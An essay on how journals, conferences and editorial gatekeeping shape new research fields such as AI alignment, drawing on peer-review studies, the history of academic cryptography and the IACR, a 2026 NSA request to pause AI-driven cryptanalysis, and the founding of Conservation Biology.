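# How new conferences and journals shape the boundaries and priorities of AI alignment research

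## What journals and conferences decide for a new research field

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems pursue what their designers or users intend, including systems more capable than people. It is part of AI safety, the wider field of preventing harm from AI, and it overlaps uneasily with AI ethics, whose researchers study harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. Researchers still dispute what AI safety includes. Like any research field, these fields depend on venues, which are the journals, conferences, workshops and moderated forums through which people select and publish research. A venue's editors and organisers decide which papers to accept, and over the years their decisions help determine which questions a newcomer can build a career on.

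In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a field's boundaries affect what researchers have to read, who works with whom, how a community sets its standards, and whom politicians treat as an expert. They argue that these effects grow stronger once people fix the boundaries in journals, conferences, funding bodies and university departments. They take this as a familiar point from sociology and do not measure it, and they are also defending their own view that research on bias or privacy is AI safety research too. Still, the mechanism is easy to understand, because an editor has to accept or reject each manuscript and so can't leave the boundary as vague as people can in conversation.

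### From submission to publication

Before any journal or conference can judge a paper on a question that no established field quite covers, the researcher has to choose where to send it. *Will anyone review this paper?* (2025) points out that authors send *Nature* what they think has a chance there. A venue's scope statement, its published account of the topics and kinds of contribution it will consider, therefore also affects papers that are never submitted and so don't appear in any record of rejections.

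At a journal, an editor or an assistant checks each submitted paper against the scope statement. At a conference, programme chairs do the editor's job and hand much of it to area chairs, each responsible for a batch of papers. Work that falls between fields is most at risk of failing this check. For example, a paper that is half philosophical argument and half small experiment can fail a check written for either kind of work.

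The next step is the desk decision, in which an editor decides whether to send the paper to outside reviewers. A refusal at this point is called a desk rejection. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* (Nikolić, 2026) describes the typical case, in which one editor quickly judges novelty, fit, priority and likely interest from the title, the abstract and a brief look at the paper. The editor usually gives no substantive reason and allows no appeal. Papers that ask a new kind of question are vulnerable at this stage because "fit" means fit with what the journal already publishes.

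Most rejections at the most selective journals happen before full peer review. Science and Humanity Lab's *Five years of submissions to Science and Science Advances* tracks the 68,047 manuscripts that *Science* received between 2015 and 2019. Editors rejected 20,755 straight away. They sent the other 47,292 to a board of several hundred outside scientists, who gave each a quick score that the authors never saw, and then rejected another 35,447. The remaining 11,845 went to full peer review, and editors accepted 4,181 of them, just over a third. In total, 88 percent of rejections came before full peer review.

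According to CU Boulder's *Want to get published in a top-tier journal?* (2026), papers on viruses, infection, RNA and immune response were six times as likely to be accepted at *Science* and its sister journal *Science Advances* as papers on politics, economics, gender and the social side of health. The published analysis, *Editorial and peer review dynamics at elite general science journals* (Zhang, LaBerge and colleagues, 2026), found that success was associated with certain topics, larger teams, more prestigious institutions and certain countries, and that these associations were generally stronger at the editors' stage than at the reviewers'. An earlier abstract by the same team, *Manuscript Characteristics Associated With Editorial Review and Peer Review Outcomes* (LaBerge, Zhang and colleagues), attributed the associations mainly to the editor's influence. These findings don't prove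 bias, and the team notes that papers from famous universities may simply be better. For topic, an unbiased outcome is hard even to define, because the editors of a general journal have to choose some mix of subjects.

Desk decisions are not arbitrary, though. *Are scientific editors reliable gatekeepers of the publication process?* describes an experiment in which ten editors judged 40 old manuscripts without knowing that half had been sent out for review. At least seven editors agreed on 29 of the manuscripts, compared with about 14 expected if each editor had tossed a coin. Nikolić, discussing similar evidence, calls the agreement modest. Even perfect agreement would be only partly reassuring for a new field, because editors with the same training can all reject the same unfamiliar work.

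If a paper passes the initial screening, the editor picks its reviewers. This choice gets little notice but can determine whether the paper is accepted. An editor who knows nobody working on the question will ask specialists in the nearest established field, who will apply that field's standards.

The reviewers then write reports. In *Peer review and gatekeeping*, Bloom (2014), who was executive editor of *The BMJ*, separates two jobs that authors tend to confuse: peers assess whether the work is sound and supports its conclusions, while editors select what is interesting or important to their readers. She admits that editors blur the distinction by consulting the same peers on both. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* describes a study that gives her distinction limited support. In reviews at the *American Sociological Review* in the 1970s, about 20 percent of positive comments and 6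 percent of negative ones concerned the choice of topic. The rest dealt with general impressions, the soundness of the argument or particular faults. The study covers only one journal half a century ago, but it suggests that reviewers mostly judge execution and that the choice of questions falls to editors almost by default. Reviewers are likely to reject work without an accepted method, such as an argument about systems that nobody has built yet.

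Experiments at machine learning conferences have found that reviewers often disagree, which leaves the editor to make one decision from conflicting reports. Divisive papers are likely to be rejected, because an editor with few places to fill can always find a paper that nobody objected to. Nikolić adds that people rank journals by citations, which gives editors an incentive to choose papers that will be cited.

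Finally, a committee may give an accepted paper an award. Graduate students notice which papers win and imitate them, so awards influence later research even though they don't exclude any papers. Editorial discretion covers scope, desk rejection, the choice of reviewers, borderline decisions and awards.

### Four functions of a venue

A journal or conference does at least four things. It certifies that someone competent has checked the work, directs attention, supplies career credit and brings people together. A new field may need some of these much more than others.

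A journal can draw attention to a paper before publication, when it invites people to review it. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Peer Review and the Diffusion of Ideas*, studied some 551,000 review invitations that one medical journal sent over ten years. They compared two groups of scientists who did not review: those who clicked a link to decline, and so had probably seen the title and abstract, and those who never answered. Before the invitation, both groups cited the manuscript's corresponding author at the same rate. Afterwards, those who had clicked cited that author about 14 percent more often than those who had not answered, or 12 percent more after adjustment for prior connections and seniority. Some people who ignore invitations may be drifting out of research, which would produce the same gap. The team therefore also used invitations that happened to go out at weekends, when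 fewer people respond for reasons unrelated to the topic, and found a larger effect. The 14 percent amounts to only about 0.002 extra citations per person per year, but the direction of the effect matters for a young field. An editor who invites reviewers from a neighbouring discipline also advertises the new field to them, even when they decline.

Journals and conferences also affect who gets career credit. CU Boulder notes that grants and tenure often depend on publication in the elite general journals. A hiring committee that cannot judge a paper on an unfamiliar subject can still go by the journal's name, so junior researchers in a field without a recognised venue take a career risk that those in other fields can avoid.

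A researcher can also get some of these things without the rest. A preprint, a paper posted publicly before or without peer review, can draw wide attention but carries no certification. A workshop brings people together and often leaves the authors free to publish the same work elsewhere. An archival venue publishes the version of record, so the authors cannot publish the paper in another journal or conference. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) found that AI safety had no independent conference, but that large AI conferences regularly held workshops and panels on it. Its researchers could therefore meet well before they had a venue of their own to certify their work.

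Conferences matter more in AI, and in computer science generally, than in most sciences. In most sciences, a conference talk reports work that will later be published in a journal, and the organisers review little more than an abstract. The leading computer science conferences review full papers against a fixed deadline, reject most of them and publish the rest in archival proceedings. The usual explanation is that results in a young, fast-moving subject went out of date during journal review, while conferences had to decide by a set date. In 1999 David Patterson, Lawrence Snyder and Jeffrey Ullman wrote a memo for the Computing Research Association, a body of North American computing departments, telling tenure committees to take conference papers seriously, above all in experimental work. After that the practice sustained itself, since researchers sent their best work where they would get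 the most credit for it. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow argued in 2009 that the system had outlived its reasons, had fractured the discipline and favoured short-term work written to deadlines.

A journal editor who sees promise in an unconventional paper can ask for a revision, find a third reviewer and wait. A conference chair with thousands of submissions and a fixed schedule can do much less of this. If the paper is rejected, its authors submit it to the next conference, where it will probably get new reviewers.

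### Two ideas from the sociology of science

In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) asked what scientists gain by separating science from everything else, rather than looking for a rule that separates them, as philosophers have long done. He called scientists' efforts to draw this line boundary-work and listed the professional goals it helps them reach. They acquire intellectual authority and career opportunities, deny these to people they label "pseudoscientists", and protect research from political interference. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall, for example, described science in two ways, both partly true. He presented it as practical and empirical when arguing against the clergy, and as theoretical and pursued for its own sake when arguing against engineers.

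Gieryn wrote mainly about the public image of science as a whole, though he thought the same style of argument could also help mark off disciplines and specialties. A scope statement is a modest example of boundary-work. Its writers pick some features of good work, such as proofs, experiments or relevance to policy, and require them of submissions. Boundary-work need not be cynical, and the excluded work may be bad. But the concept gives readers a reason to ask which rival a boundary was meant to exclude.

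Scott Frickel and Neil Gross supplied a theory of how new fields and schools win, in *A General Theory of Scientific/Intellectual Movements* (2005). By such a movement they meant a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from others in the scientific or intellectual community. Without resistance there is only ordinary growth. They proposed four conditions:

- A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status researchers are dissatisfied with the dominant ideas of their field.
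- It is more likely to succeed when its members can get hold of key resources, such as jobs, prestige and organisational support.
- It also does better with access to places where members and possible recruits meet and work together, for instance departments, laboratories and conferences.
- Its success depends on framing, meaning that members present their ideas in a way that connects with what people in the wider field already care about.

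A venue affects nearly all of this. Publishing in a journal brings researchers prestige, a workshop gives them a place to meet, and a scope statement frames the field for outsiders. High-status researchers with complaints matter too, because a journal with unknown editors can confer little prestige. An obvious weakness of the theory is that it is easy to find framing that "connected" once a movement has succeeded. Frickel and Gross offered propositions for later research to test, and success in their sense doesn't mean that a movement's ideas were right.

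### What happened to a thousand medical manuscripts

Outsiders can rarely check what editors turn away, because journals keep rejected manuscripts confidential. Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero got access to 1,008 manuscripts submitted to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (2015) reports their results, and the counts appear in a Phys.org news report, *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014). The three journals rejected 946 manuscripts and accepted 62. Editors at at least one of the journals had desk-rejected 722. Other journals later published 757 of the rejected papers. The researchers used citations as a rough measure of quality.

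On average, the editors chose well. Accepted papers received more citations than rejected ones, and papers rejected after peer review received more than those rejected without review. Papers with higher reviewer scores also tended to be cited more, although Clancy notes that the correlation was weak, and among accepted papers too weak to distinguish from noise. Studies with larger samples found similar patterns. Clancy reports that among some 30,000 submissions to four economics journals, even rejected papers received more citations when their reviewers had liked them better. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, a study of ecology journals, found that rejected manuscripts later received about 40 percent as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them.

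The finding that made the news was that the three journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them at the desk. This is weaker evidence than it looks for the concern Siler and his co-authors drew from it, that peer review is ill suited to recognising the most influential work. Rejected papers made up more than nine in ten of those eventually published, so picking 62 of the published papers at random would have missed all 14 about one time in three. Most manuscripts were also desk-rejected, so any 14 picked at random would have included about ten desk rejections. The results are consistent with editors who can tell decent papers from poor ones but are not especially good at spotting exceptional ones. A sample of 14 is too small to show whether editors are actively hostile to unconventional work.

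Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn’t imply lack of article importance* (2014) repeats the study's caution that a high citation count is not the same as importance. Bloom adds that *BMJ* editors choose papers for their effect on clinical practice and breadth of interest, and do not try to predict citations. Some of the rejected papers probably belonged in specialist journals, and some may have improved before they were published there. Publication in *The Lancet* also brings readers, so part of the accepted papers' advantage may come from the journal rather than the editors' judgment. Citations could not be counted for the 189 rejected manuscripts that never appeared in recognisable form.

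Medicine can tolerate these errors because it has many journals. According to Clancy, no highly cited paper in the sample took more than 500 days to be published elsewhere. Authors in a new field with one venue or none don't have that option, so the same rate of honest mistakes would do more harm.

### Fragmentation, capture and insularity

When the people who run venues draw boundaries badly, one possible result is fragmentation, in which groups doing related work do not read, cite or review one another. Reference lists can reveal it if two groups study the same problem under different names and hardly ever cite each other. Low cross-citation alone is not enough evidence, since specialists in unrelated problems have no reason to cite one another. Andrus and colleagues, for example, thought that AI safety, fair machine learning and research on autonomous systems with humans in control had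 real overlaps but little exchange of ideas.

A venue is captured when people with a stake in its conclusions, such as funders or the industry under study, control its agenda or standards. Industry money alone does not prove capture. A better sign is that the venue readily accepts papers that suit the sponsor but rejects equally careful papers that do not, or makes extra demands of them. Outsiders seldom see the reviews, so they usually have to rely on indirect evidence, such as a shift in published conclusions after a change of editor or sponsor.

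Insularity is a community's reliance on its own members to judge its work, with little testing by outsiders. One could measure it by counting how many of a venue's reviewers and editors are also its regular authors, and how often someone with no ties to the group has tried to replicate or refute a central result. Some insularity is unavoidable in a small field, because the competent reviewers are the authors' friends and rivals. It is still a risk, since gatekeepers tend to prefer work close to their own, a pattern that *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* mentions from earlier research. Preventing one of these failures can also cause another. For example, a journal only for specialists protects their papers from reviewers who don't understand them, but it also excludes outsiders who might catch a mistake the specialists share.

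It is much harder to show that a venue caused any of this. People start a journal when enough of them already work on a subject to fill it, so a burst of papers after the launch may have been coming anyway, and a scope statement may only record what the founders' circle already believed. Frickel and Gross's theory does not remove the problem, because a movement that can gather prestige and organisers can also start a journal. Researchers can sometimes isolate a single step, as Wang and colleagues did with weekend invitations, and Science and Humanity Lab recommends randomised trials in which reviewers do not know who the authors are, but nobody can randomise the founding of a conference. Nikolić also concedes that the fate of excluded work is inherently difficult to observe.

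If researchers changed their questions or methods soon after a venue changed its rules, and researchers in a similar field whose venues kept their rules did not, the venue probably contributed to the shift. If the shift had begun years earlier, in preprints and private meetings, the editors were more likely following it. Dated documents help most, such as a founding announcement, a revised scope statement, an editor's written reasons for a refusal, or a rejected paper that later appears in another field's journal.

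## How cryptographers built their own conferences and journal

Cryptography is the design of methods for keeping messages secret and confirming who sent them. Until the 1970s, most people who knew the subject well worked for governments. In the United States that usually meant the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two Stanford researchers working without access to classified material, published a method that lets people who have never met agree on a secret over a line anyone can overhear. It appeared in a journal of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, so anyone could read it in a library, even though the NSA regarded the technique as classified.

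Academic researchers in cryptology, which covers both designing and breaking cryptographic systems, therefore had to establish that they could publish at all before their editors could decide what was worth publishing.

### The 1977 letter

In July 1977 an IEEE member named Joseph Meyer wrote to warn the organization that cryptography papers planned for a symposium that October might expose their authors and the IEEE to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act, since the government treated some cryptography as a munition. Meyer gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA, as Wallerstein (1982) recounts in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*. Admiral Bobby Inman, then the agency's director, denied that it had tried to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

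Hellman, who was due to present two papers written with students, asked a Stanford lawyer for advice. In SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA*, he recalls that the lawyer thought applying the export rules to research was unconstitutional, but that only a court could settle it. The lawyer said Stanford would defend Hellman and appeal if he lost, but nobody from the university could go to jail for him. Hellman had wanted the students to give the talks, but the lawyer advised against it. Faculty advisers presented some of the students' papers instead, so that the speakers would have their universities' support. The IEEE held the symposium, and the government took no action.

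Patent law gave officials a more direct way to keep inventions secret. In October 1977 a foundation linked to the University of Wisconsin's Milwaukee campus applied to patent an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office told Davida that he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed its principles to anyone except federal agents. The office gave no reason and no end date. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler. Both orders drew protests and wide press coverage, and officials withdrew them before the end of 1978.

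### Review before publication

The NSA also tried to influence research through grant funding. In 1977 two of its representatives visited the National Science Foundation (NSF), a government body that funds academic research. An NSF officer agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment but would not accept unexplained recommendations against funding.

In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, who with Adi Shamir had devised the RSA encryption system. He said that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that the two men talk to the NSA about funding instead. The NSF funded Adleman anyway, on the condition that he show it any results that might need classifying and hold back publication for up to sixty days while officials decided. MIT, where Rivest worked, objected that the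 same condition was unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. After negotiation the NSF changed the wording, and Rivest got a grant in September 1981.

By then politicians were also interested. The House Committee on Government Operations (1980) devoted almost sixty pages of a report on official secrecy to what it called public cryptography. That year the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a Public Cryptography Study Group of nine members, including mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. The agency hoped the group would recommend legal controls. The members considered requiring authors to submit every cryptography paper to the NSA before publication, but rejected the idea. They had neither sought nor received security clearances, and felt they could not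 judge how much secrecy the country needed.

The group proposed a voluntary scheme. Authors would send their manuscripts to the NSA when submitting them to a journal, and the agency would return them promptly, explaining as far as it could any changes or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors and publishers could ignore the outcome. Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applies directly to working systems, and that a voluntary scheme might lead to a compulsory one.

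By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers in this way and raised concerns about two. Wallerstein reports that both cases were resolved to everyone's satisfaction. The agency seems to have used the scheme with restraint, but these figures cover only papers that authors chose to send. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, might be published before anyone recognised the danger. Wallerstein doubted that the arrangement would suit other sciences, since cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year.

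The National Academy of Sciences reviewed the wider conflict in 1982. It concluded that a policy of security through secrecy would chill science and eventually weaken American technology enough to harm security, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

### The first CRYPTO meetings and the IACR

Cryptographers began holding their own conference, CRYPTO, in 1981 at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They didn't exclude the NSA. The programme reproduced in *Big Brother in a Quantum World* lists an NSA speaker on a panel, moderated by Diffie, about how to divide responsibility between national and commercial security.

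David Chaum, who worked on technology for protecting privacy, organised the 1982 meeting and used his opening remarks to propose an international association, which became the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR). In a report collected in *Accounts of IACR Formation*, the historian David Kahn, a member of its planning committee, explained that so many cryptology conferences had taken place in a short time that someone needed to coordinate them. The association would arrange meetings and publish a bulletin. The committee also included Diffie, people from communications companies in Britain and the United States, and Ernest Brickell of Sandia National Laboratories, a government weapons laboratory. By March 1983 the association was helping to sponsor a European conference in Udine, Italy.

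The early programme covered a wide range of topics. IACR's *List of Publications* includes papers from the 1982 conference on signing contracts, protecting personal data cards, and using quantum physics to make unforgeable subway tokens. The association founded the *Journal of Cryptology* only in 1988, with Brickell as its first editor-in-chief. The field therefore had regular meetings and a membership for several years before it had its own journal to certify the work.

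The IACR made it easier for cryptographers to use a freedom to publish that they already had. The IEEE had defied the threat of prosecution in 1977, and the study group had rejected compulsory review. With the IACR, researchers no longer depended on engineering societies for which cryptography was a side interest, and a newcomer could find reviewers, colleagues and eventually jobs without a security clearance.

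The main benefit to people outside the field was a large group of experts who could examine government-backed cryptography in public. In the 1970s IBM had developed a national encryption standard with advice from the NSA, and kept some of its design reasoning secret at the agency's request. When the government wanted a replacement in 1997, it held an open competition. Academic cryptographers spent three years attacking one another's entries, and a Belgian design won. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, used an informal session at CRYPTO to warn that a random-number generator in a US government standard could contain a back door. They probably could not have given that talk at a conference that needed the NSA's approval. Documents leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, strengthened the suspicion of a back door, and the government withdrew the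 generator.

The government could still influence cryptography through technical standards, research funding and its own purchasing, as the National Research Council explained in 1996. The NSA started its own programme of unclassified research grants in 1982. Through the 1990s, the government also used export controls to restrict which products companies could sell abroad.

### Provable security as a publication standard

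Once cryptographers ran their own venues, they needed a way to tell good work from bad. In the early years, a designer would propose a system, others would try to break it, and people gained confidence in it if the attacks failed. Reviewers had only a few weeks to decide, which was too short for this process. Several promising systems were broken soon after publication, including one that Hellman had designed with his student Ralph Merkle. A different standard, which cryptographers came to call provable security, grew out of a 1982 paper by Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, then graduate students at Berkeley.

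The author begins by defining security, usually as a game. For encryption, an imagined attacker chooses two messages of equal length. Someone tosses a coin to choose one of them, encrypts it, and gives the attacker the result. The attacker then has to say which message it was. Guessing is right half the time, so the attacker's advantage is defined as 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability of a right answer. The advantage is zero for pure guessing and one for an attacker who is always right. The system counts as secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power has more than a negligible advantage. This definition is demanding because it rules out leaking even a hint about the message.

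Next the author states an assumption, typically that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve in practice. A common choice is finding the prime factors of a very large number. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, but mathematicians have long looked for a fast method without finding one.

The last step, called a reduction, connects the two. The author shows how to turn any attacker who wins the game into a procedure that solves the hard problem. If the problem is hard, no such attacker exists. The theorem therefore proves that the system is secure in the defined sense *if* the assumption holds.

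A reduction usually turns an attacker into a solver that performs worse, and the size of this loss affects how much security the theorem guarantees. Suppose nobody can solve the hard problem with a probability above one in 10²⁴ using a given amount of computing, and the reduction turns an attacker with advantage *a* into a solver that succeeds with probability *a* divided by a billion. Then the attacker's advantage is at most one in 10¹⁵, which is still tiny. If the loss were a factor of 10²⁴ instead, the theorem would be true but would guarantee nothing. Cryptographers call a reduction with little loss tight.

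Programme committees liked this standard, probably because reviewers could in principle check the argument line by line and compare two papers that used the same definition. It also suited a field in which the NSA might know more than it published, because outsiders could state exactly which assumption a system depended on even if they didn't know what the agency could break. By the 1990s, a paper proposing a new public-key system without a proof was unlikely to be accepted at CRYPTO. The standard never covered the ciphers used for most everyday encryption, which have no such proof. Cryptographers trust them because many people have tried and failed to break them. The designers and critics of these ciphers got a separate workshop, Fast Software Encryption, in 1993.

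### Koblitz and Menezes against Goldreich

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes criticized the standard in "Another Look at 'Provable Security'", which they posted in 2004 and published in the *Journal of Cryptology* in 2007. Koblitz was a number theorist who had helped invent one of the main kinds of public-key cryptography, and Menezes was a mathematician at the University of Waterloo. They thought some reductions were useful, but argued that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics often had limited relevance to cryptography and led to confusing and misleading papers. The words "proof" and "security" together suggest a certainty that no conditional theorem can give, so they preferred to speak of reductionist arguments.

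One of their examples was a method for preparing messages before RSA encryption, which Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway had published in 1994 with a security proof and which became part of industry standards. In 2001 Victor Shoup found that the proof did not establish what people thought it did. Other researchers soon supplied an argument that works for RSA, so the standard survived, but specialists had relied on the flawed proof for seven years. In this paper and its sequels, Koblitz and Menezes also criticised authors who prove a theorem with a very loose reduction and then recommend key sizes for which it guarantees almost nothing. A security definition can also omit something that real attackers do, and then even a correct proof makes a system seem safer than it is.

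Koblitz blamed the venues as well. In a 2007 essay for the American Mathematical Society's *Notices*, he described cryptographers rushing to meet conference deadlines with small, badly checked advances, and contrasted this with the slower habits of mathematicians. Lance Fortnow made the same complaint about computer science as a whole two years later.

Oded Goldreich, one of the theory's founders, replied in "On Post-Modern Cryptography" (2006). He wrote that it felt ridiculous to answer such a claim, and accused the two of basic philosophical errors and of misunderstanding 25 years of theoretical research. In his view, they blamed the approach for faults in particular papers or in how people read them. Rigorous definitions were a large part of the achievement, because designers previously could not say precisely what a secure system was supposed to do.

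On one technical matter, Goldreich was stricter than Koblitz and Menezes. Many proofs assume that a certain public function behaves as if it were perfectly random, an idealisation called the random oracle model. In 1998, Goldreich, Ran Canetti and Shai Halevi showed that some specially constructed systems are secure in this model but insecure when any real function replaces the random one. Goldreich thought that researchers relied on the model far too readily, while Koblitz and Menezes looked at the same artificial examples and kept their confidence in it.

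Shoup could find the gap in the 1994 proof only because the paper stated an exact claim, which supports Goldreich. But the gap went unnoticed for seven years, as Koblitz and Menezes might have expected, since they doubted that reviewers were reading long proofs carefully. The exchange doesn't settle how much a venue should reward a theorem. Reviewers can check whether a conclusion follows from a definition much more easily than whether the definition describes a danger that anyone faces, so a committee that asks for proofs will tend to be better at checking the first. The new Alignment Journal, whose scope centres on theorems, faces the same problem. Even so, cryptography's own journal published Koblitz and Menezes's criticism, and Goldreich's reply appeared on the IACR's preprint server.

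### Rogaway and the problem of mass surveillance

Rogaway, one of the people who had done most to make provable security useful to engineers, made a more serious charge. In December 2015 he gave an invited IACR lecture, published as "The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work". Snowden's documents had shown that the NSA and its partners were collecting communications on an enormous scale, and Rogaway argued that academic cryptographers' inability to do much about this was a failure of their field. He said cryptography is political, whether or not cryptographers care about politics, because it determines who can learn what about whom. In his view, too many of them treated it as a supply of attractive puzzles and wrote mainly for one another.

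His evidence from publication began with two early papers. Goldwasser and Micali's paper on encryption started the tradition described above. A year earlier, Chaum, who founded the IACR, had proposed a way to send email without revealing to an observer who was writing to whom. Rogaway noted that researchers had cited each paper thousands of times. Work that built on Goldwasser and Micali's paper filled the IACR's conferences, but most of the influential work that built on Chaum's appeared at conferences on computer security and privacy.

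Rogaway also found that, among CRYPTO papers acknowledging outside American funding, the share supported by the Department of Defense rose from under 15 percent between 2000 and 2010 to 65 percent between 2012 and 2015. He urged colleagues to think hard before taking such funding. The sharp rise in this share doesn't establish capture in the sense used earlier, because it doesn't show that reviewers favoured work that suited the sponsor or that researchers would have chosen different problems without the money.

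The citation evidence also has an innocent explanation. Making email untraceable for real users requires network engineering, measurement and some knowledge of how people behave, and a committee of theorists would have been poor judges of such papers. Researchers may have sent them elsewhere because they found better reviewers there. Rogaway had no record of what CRYPTO rejected or what researchers never submitted. Even so, he could point to a harm from the separation, since the researchers best trained in definitions and proofs seldom applied them to the systems that journalists and dissidents were using.

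Theorists have a good defence of working on puzzles. Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in 1985, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing why. These proofs had little practical use for decades, but engineers now use them to build private payment systems. A committee that scored papers by social benefit in 1985 might well have rejected the idea. Better cryptography may also have limited effect on surveillance that depends on laws, court orders and companies that hold their customers' data unencrypted. At a meeting in Copenhagen in 2014, the IACR's members did adopt a resolution repudiating mass surveillance and calling for research against it. Rogaway argued that researchers could easily adopt a resolution and still go on choosing the same problems. The association's bylaws list service to the public welfare as one of its purposes,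 but a programme committee has no obvious way to score a paper on that.

### Venues for the neglected work

Anonymity researchers had started their own meeting well before Rogaway's lecture. A workshop in Berkeley in 2000 grew into the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium (PETS), whose reviewers accept measurements of real networks and studies of users as well as new protocols. In 2015 its organisers started publishing the papers as a journal with several deadlines a year, which gives reviewers time to ask for revisions. But PETS also made it easier for CRYPTO's committees to regard privacy systems as outside their subject.

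Real World Crypto, which held its first workshop at Stanford in January 2013, brings academic cryptographers together with the engineers who build browsers, phones and messaging services. The organisers publish no proceedings, so an engineer can describe a system without supplying a theorem, and an academic can present work that has appeared or will appear elsewhere. The IACR later made it one of its own events. Since 2016 the meeting has hosted the Levchin Prize for practical contributions, and Rogaway was among the first winners. Cryptographers could now earn career credit for applied work without any change to the standard at CRYPTO.

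Theorists also felt crowded out, and they founded the Theory of Cryptography Conference in 2004. This suggests that the main conferences had too little room to fully satisfy any of the several kinds of author they served.

### The NSA's request of 2026

In late 2026 the NSA again asked researchers to hold back, this time at AI companies. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked the leading companies to pause such work, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. In a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two unnamed sources said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all paused at the NSA's request. The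 agency was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and to demand a first look at any significant result. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that they had promptly reported the weaknesses and had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The statement does not mention a pause, but it cites Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

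In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) accepts that researchers should disclose carefully when a discovery threatens systems in use, and welcomes closer coordination with security agencies. She objects to slowing the research itself, because cryptographers trust a system only after outsiders have had every chance to break it. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she is not neutral, but the experience of the previous fifty years mostly supports her view.

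The 1977 papers mainly offered new ways to protect messages, whereas the 2026 findings concern weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on now. The case for some delay is therefore stronger than it was in Meyer's letter. The reported restrictions also go further than the scheme of the early 1980s, which applied to finished manuscripts, let authors appeal and left the final decision to them. A pause stops the work before there is a manuscript.

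The AI companies are also in a different position from Hellman, whose university promised to defend him and who had a professional society willing to go ahead with his talk. They need the government's goodwill on many other matters, and VandeHei reports that the administration has already rejected or pulled back several of their models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. Some cryptographers and AI researchers are frustrated, according to Geo News, and foreign cryptographers could be barred from reading their own results if those results are classified.

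Soghoian (2026), a security expert, notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that academic cryptographers have said little in public about the undisclosed findings. Soghoian understands that those who know the details have promised secrecy and would risk losing access if they spoke. Anthropic had published other results, on the mathematics behind the newer standards, on November 30, and within days outside cryptographers judged them interesting but no threat to systems in use. Those cryptographers cannot check the findings that the companies gave only to the government.

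## How the journal Conservation Biology handled a field with a mission

Rogaway thought cryptographers had lost sight of the public good. Conservation biologists founded their field in the 1980s for a public purpose, to stop people from driving other species to extinction. The editors of the field's main journal, *Conservation Biology*, therefore had to decide how far a scientific paper may argue for action.

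### Soulé's crisis discipline

In *What is Conservation Biology?*, the field's best-known founding statement, the population biologist Michael Soulé (1985) called conservation biology a "crisis discipline", meaning that its practitioners, like surgeons, often have to act before they know all the facts. In western New Guinea, for example, loggers and settlers were moving in so fast that the Indonesian government planned its national parks in a hurry. No biologist had visited two of the largest areas recommended, but they seemed likely to hold species found nowhere else, and later expeditions confirmed that they did. The government fixed the park boundaries in 1981, and within four years development had ruled out all but minor changes.

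Soulé listed the field's basic assumptions in two sets. One set concerned how nature works, and researchers could test it. He held, for instance, that once a population falls below somewhere between 10 and 30 individuals, chance variation in births and deaths makes extinction much more likely. The other set consisted of four value statements:

- The diversity of organisms is good.
- Ecological complexity is good.
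- Evolution is good.
- The diversity of life has value in itself, whatever its use to people.

He called the last of these the most fundamental, and admitted that nobody could test or prove that diversity is good. He wrote that even if the loss of species turned land into desert, it would not follow logically that this was bad. But he thought ethical norms were part of any discipline with a mission, and he compared conservation biology with cancer biology, whose researchers take it for granted that tumours are bad.

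The comparison with cancer treatment works less well when people want different things. Nearly everyone involved in treating a cancer wants the patient to live, while a logger and a biologist may disagree about what a forest is for. Soulé's value statements imply that losing an owl species is bad, but they don't establish how many jobs a government should sacrifice to prevent it. An author could accept all four statements and still have no scientific basis for demanding a logging ban at the end of a paper.

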